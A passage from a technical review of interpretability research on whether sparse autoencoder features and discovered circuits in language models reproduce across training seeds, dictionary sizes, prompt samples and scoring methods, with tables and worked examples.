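Song and colleagues also made some features more common than others, as in natural language. They divided 800 features into 10 groups of 80, made the groups progressively rarer, and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents for a group was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group would get about 38 latents and the rarest would get one or two. Common features were also recovered more accurately. This could explain why very rare latents have low stability on real models: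 the SAE has too few latents for all the rare features, and small differences between runs determine which ones it represents.

These tests support using agreement as a rough guide, but they use random, independent feature directions, which are a favourable case. They don't include features that lie on curves, features that share a plane, or features that are special cases of others, as labradors are of dogs.

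The synthetic model in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* has 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty have their own directions, and the other 20 lie in a shared two-dimensional plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features at strength 1, about 1.6 of which come from the plane on average. TopK SAEs found the 80 ordinary features under nearly every seed. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly, but as a group these latents covered a similar subspace from one seed to the next.

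Rotation within the plane doesn't seem to fully explain the 25% match rate for the circle. Three evenly spaced latents in a plane, rotated at random, would match about 75% of the time at a cut-off of 0.7, and four or more would always match. The lower rate suggests that many of the learned latents also point partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mix in some of the ordinary features.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether they could still recover the 20 true directions. They selected activations with exactly one active unstable latent and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. Each remainder should be close to one of the true directions, so they clustered the remainders and used each cluster's centre as a new decoder vector. The new vectors were substantially closer to the true directions.

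The data therefore contained information about these features that the SAEs had not extracted. Retraining the encoder with the improved vectors held fixed did not improve explained variance, so the SAE's training objective did not reward finding them. The ambiguity here differs from that of the evenly covered circle, where the activations don't favour any set of directions. In this model the activations do favour one set, but the SAE's loss is almost the same for others. A better objective could help only with this second kind of ambiguity. The clustering method is not a practical remedy, because it requires the number of hidden features to be known in advance.

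### Dictionary size and canonical units

If SAEs found the true units of a model, we would expect an SAE of some width to have a complete set of latents, none of which could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical and argue that no width provides them. In the stitching experiment behind their 0.7 cut-off, adding some of a larger SAE's latents to a smaller SAE improved the smaller one's reconstruction, which is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete.

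To test whether the larger dictionary's latents were indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary's decoder vectors in place of activations. The meta-SAE approximates each vector as a combination of a few simpler directions. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. The researchers conclude that small SAEs miss features while large ones contain combinations of them, and recommend choosing the width that suits the task.

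The evidence from meta-SAEs is weaker than the evidence from stitching, because a vector can be close to a sum of other vectors and still represent something they don't. The directions for "famous", "German" and "scientist" together also describe Max Planck, so a model that stores facts about Einstein in particular needs something more than those three directions.

Peng and colleagues find decompositions in the opposite direction, with latents from a smaller SAE breaking down into latents from a larger one. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to many uses of "transform". It was approximately a mixture of several latents from an SAE with 131,072, including one for the Transformers films and toys and one for electrical transformers. By this account, latents in smaller SAEs are "molecules" made from the simpler latents of larger SAEs. Since latents from either size can look like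 mixtures of latents from the other, decomposition alone can't show which ones are basic.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues make the most direct case that basic features exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features, called atoms, from a fixed set of $M$. They also assume that the inputs are rich, meaning that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs in many different proportions. The atoms are then unique in the sense that any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use more latents for some of them. If that dictionary has fewer than $M$ entries, it must sometimes use at least $2K$ latents.

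They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and could save space with the invented word "sidewalktree". But to mention a tree on its own, this person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", which would cancel the saving. Separate words are more efficient as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes occur separately.

Real SAEs are too small to include every atom and don't reconstruct exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle: an SAE of limited width with a suitable $k$ recovers the most common atoms first. An atom is certain to appear if it is sufficiently common compared with all the atoms that don't fit. They tested the theory's predictions on two text embedding models.

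One prediction is that small SAEs share many features with larger ones, and about 70% did recur across widths. Another is that SAEs trained on different texts share the features common to both texts. With 16,384 latents, between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and the median was 1%.

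The third prediction is that general features lost as an SAE grows will return when it grows further. Peng and colleagues measured how well single latents identified categories in three hierarchies (words by their first letters, places, and biological species). For every level, average accuracy was highest at one of the two largest widths. A feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the SAE grew, then improved. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest ones, which suggests that splitting came mostly from setting $k$ too low.

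This seems to contradict Dorrell's argument that general features and their special cases can't coexist in an optimal dictionary, but the two theories assume different losses. Dorrell's loss penalizes total strength, so using an extra latent for "dog" always adds to the penalty. A TopK SAE adds no penalty for an extra latent as long as the number of active latents stays within $k$. Whether a general feature survives may therefore depend more on the sparsity rule and $k$ than on the model.

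Peng and colleagues' results are good evidence that many features aren't just accidents of one training run. The experiments didn't vary the seed alone, but SAEs of different widths can't share all their starting weights, so the features that recurred did so despite a change in starting weights as well. A model with some sharply defined features and some curved ones would also produce partial overlap, so the results don't show that everything in a model consists of atoms. Between 41% and 74% of directions had no match on the other dataset. The richness assumption fails for concepts like dogs and labradors, although Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for simple hierarchies.

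### Agreement is not the same as truth

That version for hierarchies shows how two correct SAEs can disagree. Suppose feature $j$ is a special case of feature $i$, with strengths $z_j$ and $z_i$ and directions $a_j$ and $a_i$. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

Both sides describe the same activation, with the two latents active on exactly the same inputs, but the direction for the special case has changed. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are perpendicular and $\lambda$ is 1.5, the old and new directions for $j$ have a cosine of 0.55. Two SAEs could therefore both identify labrador texts perfectly and still fail to match at a cosine threshold of 0.7. Decoder vectors don't have to agree for a result to be correct, which is one reason to compare when latents are active as well as their directions.

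Agreement isn't sufficient either. With six evenly spaced latents on the circle instead of three, rotating them never leaves a latent more than 30 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so every latent has a match with a cosine of at least 0.87. The directions are still just as arbitrary as before. Agreement can also mislead in the dog example. If the loss favours a latent for all dogs except labradors, well-trained SAEs will tend to learn it from every seed, and they will all lack a general latent for dogs.

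PCA is the extreme case because an exact calculation has no random starting weights. Repeating it on the same activations returns the same directions, apart from their signs, so it would beat every SAE on seed agreement. That would mean little, since hardly any of those directions recurred in Peng and colleagues' comparison when the texts changed.

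## Training methods that make sparse autoencoders agree

The easiest way to make two SAEs agree is to start them from the same weights. Google DeepMind did this in Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose questioned the good matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers in that collection because the SAEs shared a seed. The matched features may well exist in both layers, but the number of matches probably overstates how often independent runs would find them. Retraining the SAE for one of the layers with a new seed would show by how much.

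When sparse autoencoders agree because they were trained from the same seed, their agreement is not evidence about the model, since the choice of seed is arbitrary. Other ways of raising agreement change the training method. With any of these, the runs may agree because they recovered the model's features or because training imposed the same rule on all of them.

### Ordered latents

An ordinary SAE has the same loss if two of its latents swap places. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, remove this freedom. They build on Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct activations from a few nested parts of the dictionary, such as the first 500 latents and the first 2,000, as well as from the whole. An ordered SAE has to do so for every possible length:

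$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p(\ell)\,\|x - \hat{x}_\ell\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the active latents among the first $\ell$, and $p(\ell)$ is the weight on prefix length $\ell$. The first latent can contribute to the reconstruction at every length, so training tends to make it learn the feature that reduces the error most.

Matching algorithms ignore the order of latents, so fixing the order can raise the overlap only if the loss also changes which features the SAE learns. Wang and colleagues present a theorem that, when the true dictionary is unique apart from its order, the optimal ordered SAE recovers it with the most common features first. The proof seems to need a further assumption about how strong the features are. Suppose one feature occurs alone in 90% of activations with strength 1, and a perpendicular feature occurs alone in the other 10% with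 strength 10. Leaving out the common feature adds 0.9 to the average squared error, while leaving out the rare one adds 10, so minimizing the loss puts the rare one first.

The synthetic test avoids this problem because every feature has the same distribution of strengths. It has 100 features in 80 dimensions, five of which appear in each activation, and some features are much more common than others. The table shows average cosines after one-to-one matching, over ten seeds.

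| SAE | Similarity between seeds | Similarity to true features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed lengths | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random lengths | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAEs recovered the true features much better than the others, a larger improvement than expected from their agreement with each other. Wang and colleagues were surprised that a more constrained method also had the lowest error, so they ran a second test based on Song and colleagues' synthetic data. In that test, the ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the alternatives but reconstructed less accurately. The large gain in the table may therefore depend on details of the first set-up.

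On Gemma-2-2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents were less stable overall than both kinds of Matryoshka SAE. They were more stable only in the early part of the dictionary, and the random-length Matryoshka SAEs overtook them somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. The ordered SAEs also reconstructed activations slightly worse, so the researchers compared checkpoints with similar losses. Ordering seems to make a core of important latents more reproducible and the rest less reproducible.

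### A penalty on large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests a standard remedy for problems with many nearly equal solutions, which is to prefer the solution with the smallest weights. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2^2 + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2\right)$$

where the squared norms are sums of squared weights. In the language-model experiments the decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1, so the penalty affects only the encoder. A latent that helps reconstruction too little to justify its encoder weights shrinks towards zero and dies.

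For TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule from under 2% to about 35%. But it also killed about 90% of the latents. At $k = 40$, a regularized SAE had 1,699 live latents, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. By these figures, the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller increase proportionally than the rise in their share.

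Agreement without the penalty was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of the unregularized latents had a decoder match above 0.7. Lim and colleagues found about 64% of their labelled latents stable on the same layer of nearly the same model, using SAEs half as wide trained on a billion tokens. The penalty might add much less to an SAE that is already fairly stable.

The same study also tested steering by adding five times a latent's decoder vector to the residual stream while the model wrote. A language model then judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. However, the 13.0% covers only the 185 of 300 sampled latents from the regularized SAE that had usable descriptions, whereas all 300 from the unregularized SAE had them. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%, and chance could easily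 produce the remaining difference from 6.3%. Among latents with usable descriptions, the description's score predicted steering success better with the penalty, but the correlation was still weak (0.14, compared with 0.06 without it).

A smaller SAE without the penalty might do equally well, since Paulo and Belrose found that narrower SAEs overlap more. The researchers didn't train one, but they suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same features. If so, the penalty would mostly be an automatic way to choose the width, which would still be useful but would not show that the surviving latents are closer to the model's own features.

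### Dictionary vectors built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where dictionary vectors can lie. Each decoder vector has to be a weighted average of real activations:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the activations $a_j$. Averaging hundreds of millions of activations directly would need too many weights, so the researchers group the activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version adds a short correction vector to each average.

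On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the average matched cosine between runs rose from 0.54 for TopK SAEs to 0.93 for relaxed archetypal SAEs. Explained variance hardly changed (89.5% and 89.3%, respectively). Older factorization methods were about as stable but explained at most 67% of the variance. This is the largest gain in agreement with almost no loss in reconstruction, but it may not carry over to text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that archetypal SAEs did not reach competitive reconstruction on language-model activations.

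The runs may agree because they start from the same dictionary, rather than because of the convex hull constraint. Fel and colleagues standardize the activations first, which normally puts their average at zero. Zero then lies inside the hull, so the hull contains a short vector in every direction that the activations span, and the constraint rules out none of these directions. In their published pseudocode, the weights $w_{ij}$ start as an identity matrix, which makes the initial dictionary a list of cluster centres. If all runs use the same centres, they all begin with the same dictionary, much like the SAEs in Gemma Scope. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for each run would test whether this shared start causes the agreement.

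A test with known objects gives better evidence. The researchers made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave the SAE one latent per object in the set. For each object, they found the latent that best indicated whether that object was in the image. A latent that was never active would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, because most objects are missing from each image. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs averaged 81% accuracy and relaxed archetypal SAEs 94%. Clustering alone scored 77%, so starting from cluster centres doesn't explain the result. Relaxed archetypal SAEs evidently separate known objects better, at least when the number of objects is known in advance.

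A second test compared dictionary vectors with the directions that image classifiers use to identify each class. With 32,000 latents, the average similarity to the closest vector rose from 0.17 to 0.56 on ConvNeXt and from 0.29 to 0.50 on ViT. Because these directions affect the model's output, this is also evidence of recovery. But with only 512 latents, the same relaxed version scored below TopK on ConvNeXt. Averages of activations may also have an advantage in this test, because classifiers tend to place the activations of a class near that class's direction.

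### Designs aimed at identifiability

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) count an SAE as identifiable only if retraining produces a matching dictionary and the retrained SAE activates the corresponding latents, at about the same strengths, on each input. They prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. Two SAEs with the same dictionary could therefore lead to different interpretations of the same text.

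They make three changes to a TopK SAE:

- Signed latents: strengths can be negative, and the SAE keeps the $k$ largest in absolute value. One latent can then replace two that point in opposite directions.
- Overlap penalty: for the $2k$ latents that respond most strongly to an input, the loss adds a multiple of the sum of their squared cosines with one another. This discourages latents that could substitute for each other.
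- Five-step encoder: the encoder revises its choice of latents several times, so that latents with overlapping directions can take account of each other.

Two SAEs provably have nearly the same dictionary and activation strengths if the active latents overlap little, the reconstruction error is low and the features occur in varied enough combinations.

The table adds the changes one at a time. "Active overlap" is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in either. The synthetic data have 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, and the SAEs on Pythia-160M have 4,096 latents with $k = 40$.

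| SAE | Synthetic: cosine | Synthetic: active overlap | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: active overlap | Pythia: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With signed latents | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder too | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full design was almost perfectly consistent and had almost no reconstruction error. The true dictionary is essentially unique in such data, so this is strong evidence that the design recovered the true features. The comparison with TopK is less fair because the synthetic features have both positive and negative strengths, and an ordinary latent can't be negative.

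On Pythia-160M, the full design had the lowest error but agreed slightly less than plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimization, because the more flexible encoder can represent good solutions but training doesn't reliably reach the same one. Signed latents alone gave the best agreement, with slightly higher error. An overlap of 0.40 means about 23 of the 40 latents active in one SAE have an active counterpart in the other, and 0.63 means about 31. So even when dictionaries have an average cosine similarity of 0.87, about a quarter of the latents used to explain a typical activation differ.

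### Combining several SAEs

Another approach is to use the differences between runs instead of trying to remove them. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) tests two ways to combine SAEs. Bagging trains several SAEs from different seeds and averages their reconstructions. This is equivalent to joining the dictionaries end to end and dividing each latent's strength by the number of SAEs. In boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the previous ones.

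Ensembling eight SAEs on Gemma-2-2B raised explained variance from 92.0% to 97.4% with bagging and to 99.5% with boosting. Much of this gain comes from using more latents at once. On Pythia-160M, a single SAE had about 130 active latents per token and the ensembles had about 1,000, although the activations have only 768 dimensions.

Gadgil and colleagues measure stability by the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in any of the other runs. On Gemma-2-2B, bagging raised stability from 0.58 to 0.63, while boosting left it at 0.58. Bagging gives each latent eight times as many candidates for a match, but it doesn't change how any SAE trains, so the latents are no more reproducible than before. The later conference version of *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* makes a fairer comparison, with a single large SAE that has as many latents as the ensemble, and still finds that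 the ensemble has better reconstruction and stability.

Duplicate latents can also hinder interventions. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to identify professions from biographies in which gender and profession were linked, then removed the 20 latents most related to gender. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means matching a classifier trained on balanced data. For professors and nurses, a single SAE scored 0.04, bagging 0.02 and boosting 0.07. Bagging probably did worse because copies of the removed latents still carried gender information. All three scores are low, so boosting is only a modest improvement.

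Gerasimov and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, deal with duplicates by building a pooled dictionary:

1. Go through the latents of several independently trained SAEs, keeping each one only if its decoder cosine with every latent already kept is below 0.7.
2. Estimate each kept latent's reappearance probability.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest probabilities.
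4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The resulting SAE had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary TopK SAE, and nearly the same explained variance. An SAE built from the least probable latents did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same short training. Changing the loss to give more weight to errors in directions with little variation also reduced instability, but it substantially lowered explained variance. Pooling avoids that drop, though it requires training several SAEs first.

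The pooled SAE also did about as well as an ordinary one on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Its latents had better descriptions (0.850 vs. 0.818) and identified known concepts slightly better (0.673 vs. 0.656). It did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents, one measuring whether this corrects a biased classifier (0.258 vs. 0.269) and the other whether it affects only the intended concept (0.090 vs. 0.107).

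Pooling relies less on convention than the other methods because the original SAEs were trained without being made to agree, and it keeps the latents that recurred across them. But its low instability is partly guaranteed, because it selects latents for stability. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate groups of seeds and compare them. Pooling also preserves any error that the TopK objective causes in every run.

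### The argument for putting consistency first

Song and colleagues give several reasons for making consistency a priority. Describing thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and if the latents change with the seed, someone has to repeat that work after every retraining. Consistency also gives outsiders more reason to trust an SAE when a company trains it on private data and publishes only the dictionary and its descriptions. They can't check the latents against the data, but repeated runs can at least rule out accidents of initialization. People who steer a model or remove unwanted knowledge from it also treat a latent as a definite thing to act on.

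Song and colleagues respond to several objections to requiring stability. One is that an SAE is only a useful way to divide up the activations. They reply that a division is more useful if it is stable. Another is that demanding stability could discourage exploration. They accept single runs for exploration, but want measured stability behind claims about causes or safety. Some people care more about circuits than features, but Song and colleagues answer that a circuit made of unstable features is hard to verify.

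These are good reasons to measure consistency, but they don't make it a safe target. Song and colleagues criticize methods that force agreement. They argue that aligning SAEs during training treats the effect rather than the cause, and that archetypal constraints may limit what an SAE can represent. A constrained method can also consistently learn the wrong features. In Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments, agreement between seeds served as a practical lower bound on how well the SAEs had recovered the true features, but Wang and colleagues' synthetic data provide a counterexample. Their ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other but only 0.48 to the true features, so the runs partly converged on the same wrong directions. The fixed-length Matryoshka SAEs agreed less with each other but recovered the true features slightly better.

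Choosing an SAE for its consistency can also make it less useful for interventions. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, signed latents gave the most consistent dictionaries but did worse than plain TopK at correcting a biased classifier (0.330 vs. 0.381) and at affecting only the intended concept (0.031 vs. 0.043). The first test may favour TopK, because setting a latent to zero clearly means "absent" only if the latent can't be negative. Adding the overlap penalty made the SAEs slightly less consistent but improved both scores, to 0.348 and 0.043.

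## Repeating circuit discovery on new prompts

SAE training starts from random weights, but the standard methods for finding circuits don't train anything. EAP-IG returns the same edges every time if the prompts and settings are the same. The randomness comes from which prompts are sampled, which is why Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate.

### From edge effects to a circuit

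For a single pair of clean and corrupted prompts, the effect $S_i(e)$ of patching an edge $e$ on the output measure $Y$ is an exact number. Uncertainty comes in when the researcher averages over $n$ pairs to estimate the edge's effect on the task as a whole:

$$\hat{S}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i(e)$$

The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages, so the choice between two nearly tied edges can depend on which prompts were sampled. Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place in a circuit, with true average effects of 0.11 and 0.10, and each edge's effect has a standard deviation across prompts as large as its average. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge would be chosen about 25% of the time, assuming the two effects vary independently. With 1,000 prompts, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

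The Jaccard index $J$ of two circuits is lower than the share of edges they have in common, unless the circuits are identical or have no edges in common. Two circuits of equal size share $2J/(1+J)$ of their edges, so an index of 0.561 means they share about 72%, and 0.8 means about 89%. Changing one edge also lowers the index more when the circuits are small. Replacing one edge in a circuit of seven gives 6/8 = 0.75, while replacing one in a circuit of 100 gives 99/101 ≈ 0.98.

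### How much an edge's effect varies

Méloux and colleagues first measured the effects exactly instead of approximating them with gradients. This takes so many runs that they did it only for GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-Than. In the Greater-Than task, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the metric is the total probability it gives to endings above 32 minus the total it gives to the other endings.

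The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean, while with EAP it often exceeded the mean. EAP's scores were generally smaller than the exact effects but varied more relative to their size, so the approximation adds noise to the variation already in the model.

The averages are still useful. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to tell a strong edge from a negligible one, but not to rank edges of similar strength. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this kind of graph, so there may well be many near-ties around any cut-off.

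### Circuits from resampled prompts

The main experiment used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and the version of Llama 3.2 1B trained to follow instructions. The tasks included IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. The researchers varied the prompts in three ways. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the existing prompts, generated new datasets of the same general kind, and paraphrased the prompts.

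The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The last column shows the circuit error under the bootstrap, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
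| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| IOI | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |

The overall averages were 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average excludes subject-verb agreement because the researchers considered its prompts too simple to paraphrase. For the five combinations with all three measurements, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

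Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. The comparison is hard to interpret because bootstrap datasets should vary about as much as new datasets of the same size and kind, yet the circuits for Llama 3.2 1B on IOI had an error of 0.66 with bootstrap datasets and only 0.15 with new ones. The two sets of prompts apparently differed in more than how the researchers sampled them.

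GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement means only that the same edge came first every time, because the circuit had a single edge with these settings. The two Llama models also had fairly stable circuits on this task, but those circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 75% of prompts, so a search can repeatedly return a poor circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the circuits in the table, only the one-edge circuit passes. A fixed minimum also affects circuits of different sizes unequally, since replacing a single edge would put any circuit with fewer than nine edges below 0.8. Researchers could report the number of edges along with the index, or give more weight to strong edges. Méloux and colleagues note that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core surrounded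 by edges that appear only some of the time.

### The same prompts with other settings

The researchers also kept the prompts fixed and changed how they scored edges. This table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Each cell gives the circuit's Jaccard index with the median circuit of the seven settings, followed by the number of edges in the cell's own circuit.

| Scoring method | Combined by | Patched with | Greater-Than | IOI | Agreement |
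|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 0.42 (23) | 0.29 (3) | 0.54 (18) |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 0.10 (17) | 0.13 (12) | 0.53 (24) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 0.09 (10) | 1.00 (6) | 0.84 (21) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean activation | 1.00 (28) | 0.18 (7) | 0.96 (24) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean at each position | 0.30 (33) | 1.00 (6) | 0.81 (22) |
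| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 0.57 (16) | 0.18 (7) | 1.00 (25) |
| Two-point gradient | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 0.42 (16) | 0.07 (9) | 0.58 (16) |

One of the two versions of EAP-IG changes the model's input step by step, and the other changes the activations inside the model. The two-point method averages the gradient at the clean and corrupted prompts, with no steps in between. On Greater-Than, the circuit with an index of 0.09 shares only 3 edges with the median circuit, and on IOI, the circuit with an index of 0.07 shares only 1.

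Many of these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour well enough to be treated as competing mechanisms. The five IOI circuits patched with the corrupted prompt all had an error of 0.69, whether they had 3 edges or 12, most likely because none of them restored much of the model's behaviour. The results for GPT-2 small on IOI are more informative because the errors were between 0.10 and 0.14. Three settings returned the same 20 edges, while EAP-IG on activations returned five edges, only one of which was among those 20.

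The circuit also depends partly on how researchers corrupt the input. In another test on GPT-2 small, the researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent each token. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. An edge may matter after a small disturbance but not after a large one.

### Instability and non-identifiability

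Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which researchers can measure, from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because sampling noise and approximation errors also make circuits change, and better methods could reduce both.

In some of the GPT-2 small results, the Jaccard indices under the bootstrap clustered around more than one value. The search could be switching between a few distinct circuits that fit about equally well, or a few borderline edges could be entering and leaving together. Méloux and colleagues don't claim to know which.

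If circuits keep changing as the number of prompts grows, sampling noise can't be the only cause. Finding a stable circuit doesn't rule out others that explain the behaviour equally well, because a fixed scoring rule will usually pick the same one each time. Finding those alternatives requires a search designed to list them.

### A score with less noise

Part of the instability seems to come from the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement called CEAP, based on an older measure known as conductance. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps and record the gradient at each step. For one number $a$ in the activation that an edge carries, the scores are

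$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}\bigg|_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}\bigg|_k\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

EAP-IG gives every step the same weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved during that step.

In an example from Wu and colleagues' proof, two branches of a network add their outputs. The first branch's activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the gradients at those steps are 1, 0 and 1, so its true contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or about 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 1.11. The second branch moves by 1 at every step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its contribution is 1 by either method. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first branch higher, although patching the second would change the output more.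 CEAP ranks them correctly, and the researchers prove that it always does when branches' outputs are added.

The proof concerns the ranking of edges, not how much the ranking changes between samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG is a noisy version of CEAP. The error in the EAP-IG score relative to the true effect depends on the activation's path, which differs from prompt to prompt, so removing it would plausibly also make the averages more stable.

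They tested this on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each of the same three tasks, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, depending on the model, task and number of edges. Four samples give only six pairs to compare, but the pattern held across many settings.

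A method could score perfectly on this test by returning the same circuit whatever the task. Wu and colleagues therefore also checked unfaithfulness,

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the output measure between the corrupted and the clean prompt. CEAP was about as faithful as EAP-IG, with no consistent advantage either way. Its circuits are steadier but don't reproduce the model's behaviour any better.

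### Different wordings, different circuits

Better scoring doesn't help if the model handles different prompts in different ways. To test this, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each one separately. The prompts were built from 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. Some were as short as "The" and a noun, while others put more words before the verb, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and".

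The circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group. Circuits also depended on the wording for IOI, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small. The evidence is less clear for IOI in GPT-2 small, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the network's edges, had an average unfaithfulness above 0.2.

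Averaging over such prompts can produce a circuit that doesn't describe any one mechanism. Suppose a model uses one set of 100 edges for wording A and a completely different set of 100 for wording B. Each edge has an effect of 1 on its own wording and 0 on the other. The result then depends on the mix of prompts and on how many edges the researcher keeps:

- In a sample with 52 A prompts and 48 B prompts, A's edges average 0.52 and B's average 0.48. A rule that keeps 100 edges returns A's circuit. If the next sample has 48 A prompts and 52 B prompts, the same rule returns B's circuit, and the Jaccard index between the two is 0.
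- If 60% of all prompts use wording A, large samples will almost always return A's circuit. The index will be 1, but the circuit will explain nothing about the other 40% of prompts.
- A rule that keeps 200 edges returns both sets together. That circuit is stable and faithful, but no prompt uses more than half of it.

With an even mix, the standard deviation of each edge's effect equals its mean. That much variation in real data could come from a mixture like this as easily as from noise. If a mixture were the cause, the remedy would be to sort the prompts before averaging, since collecting more of them wouldn't help.

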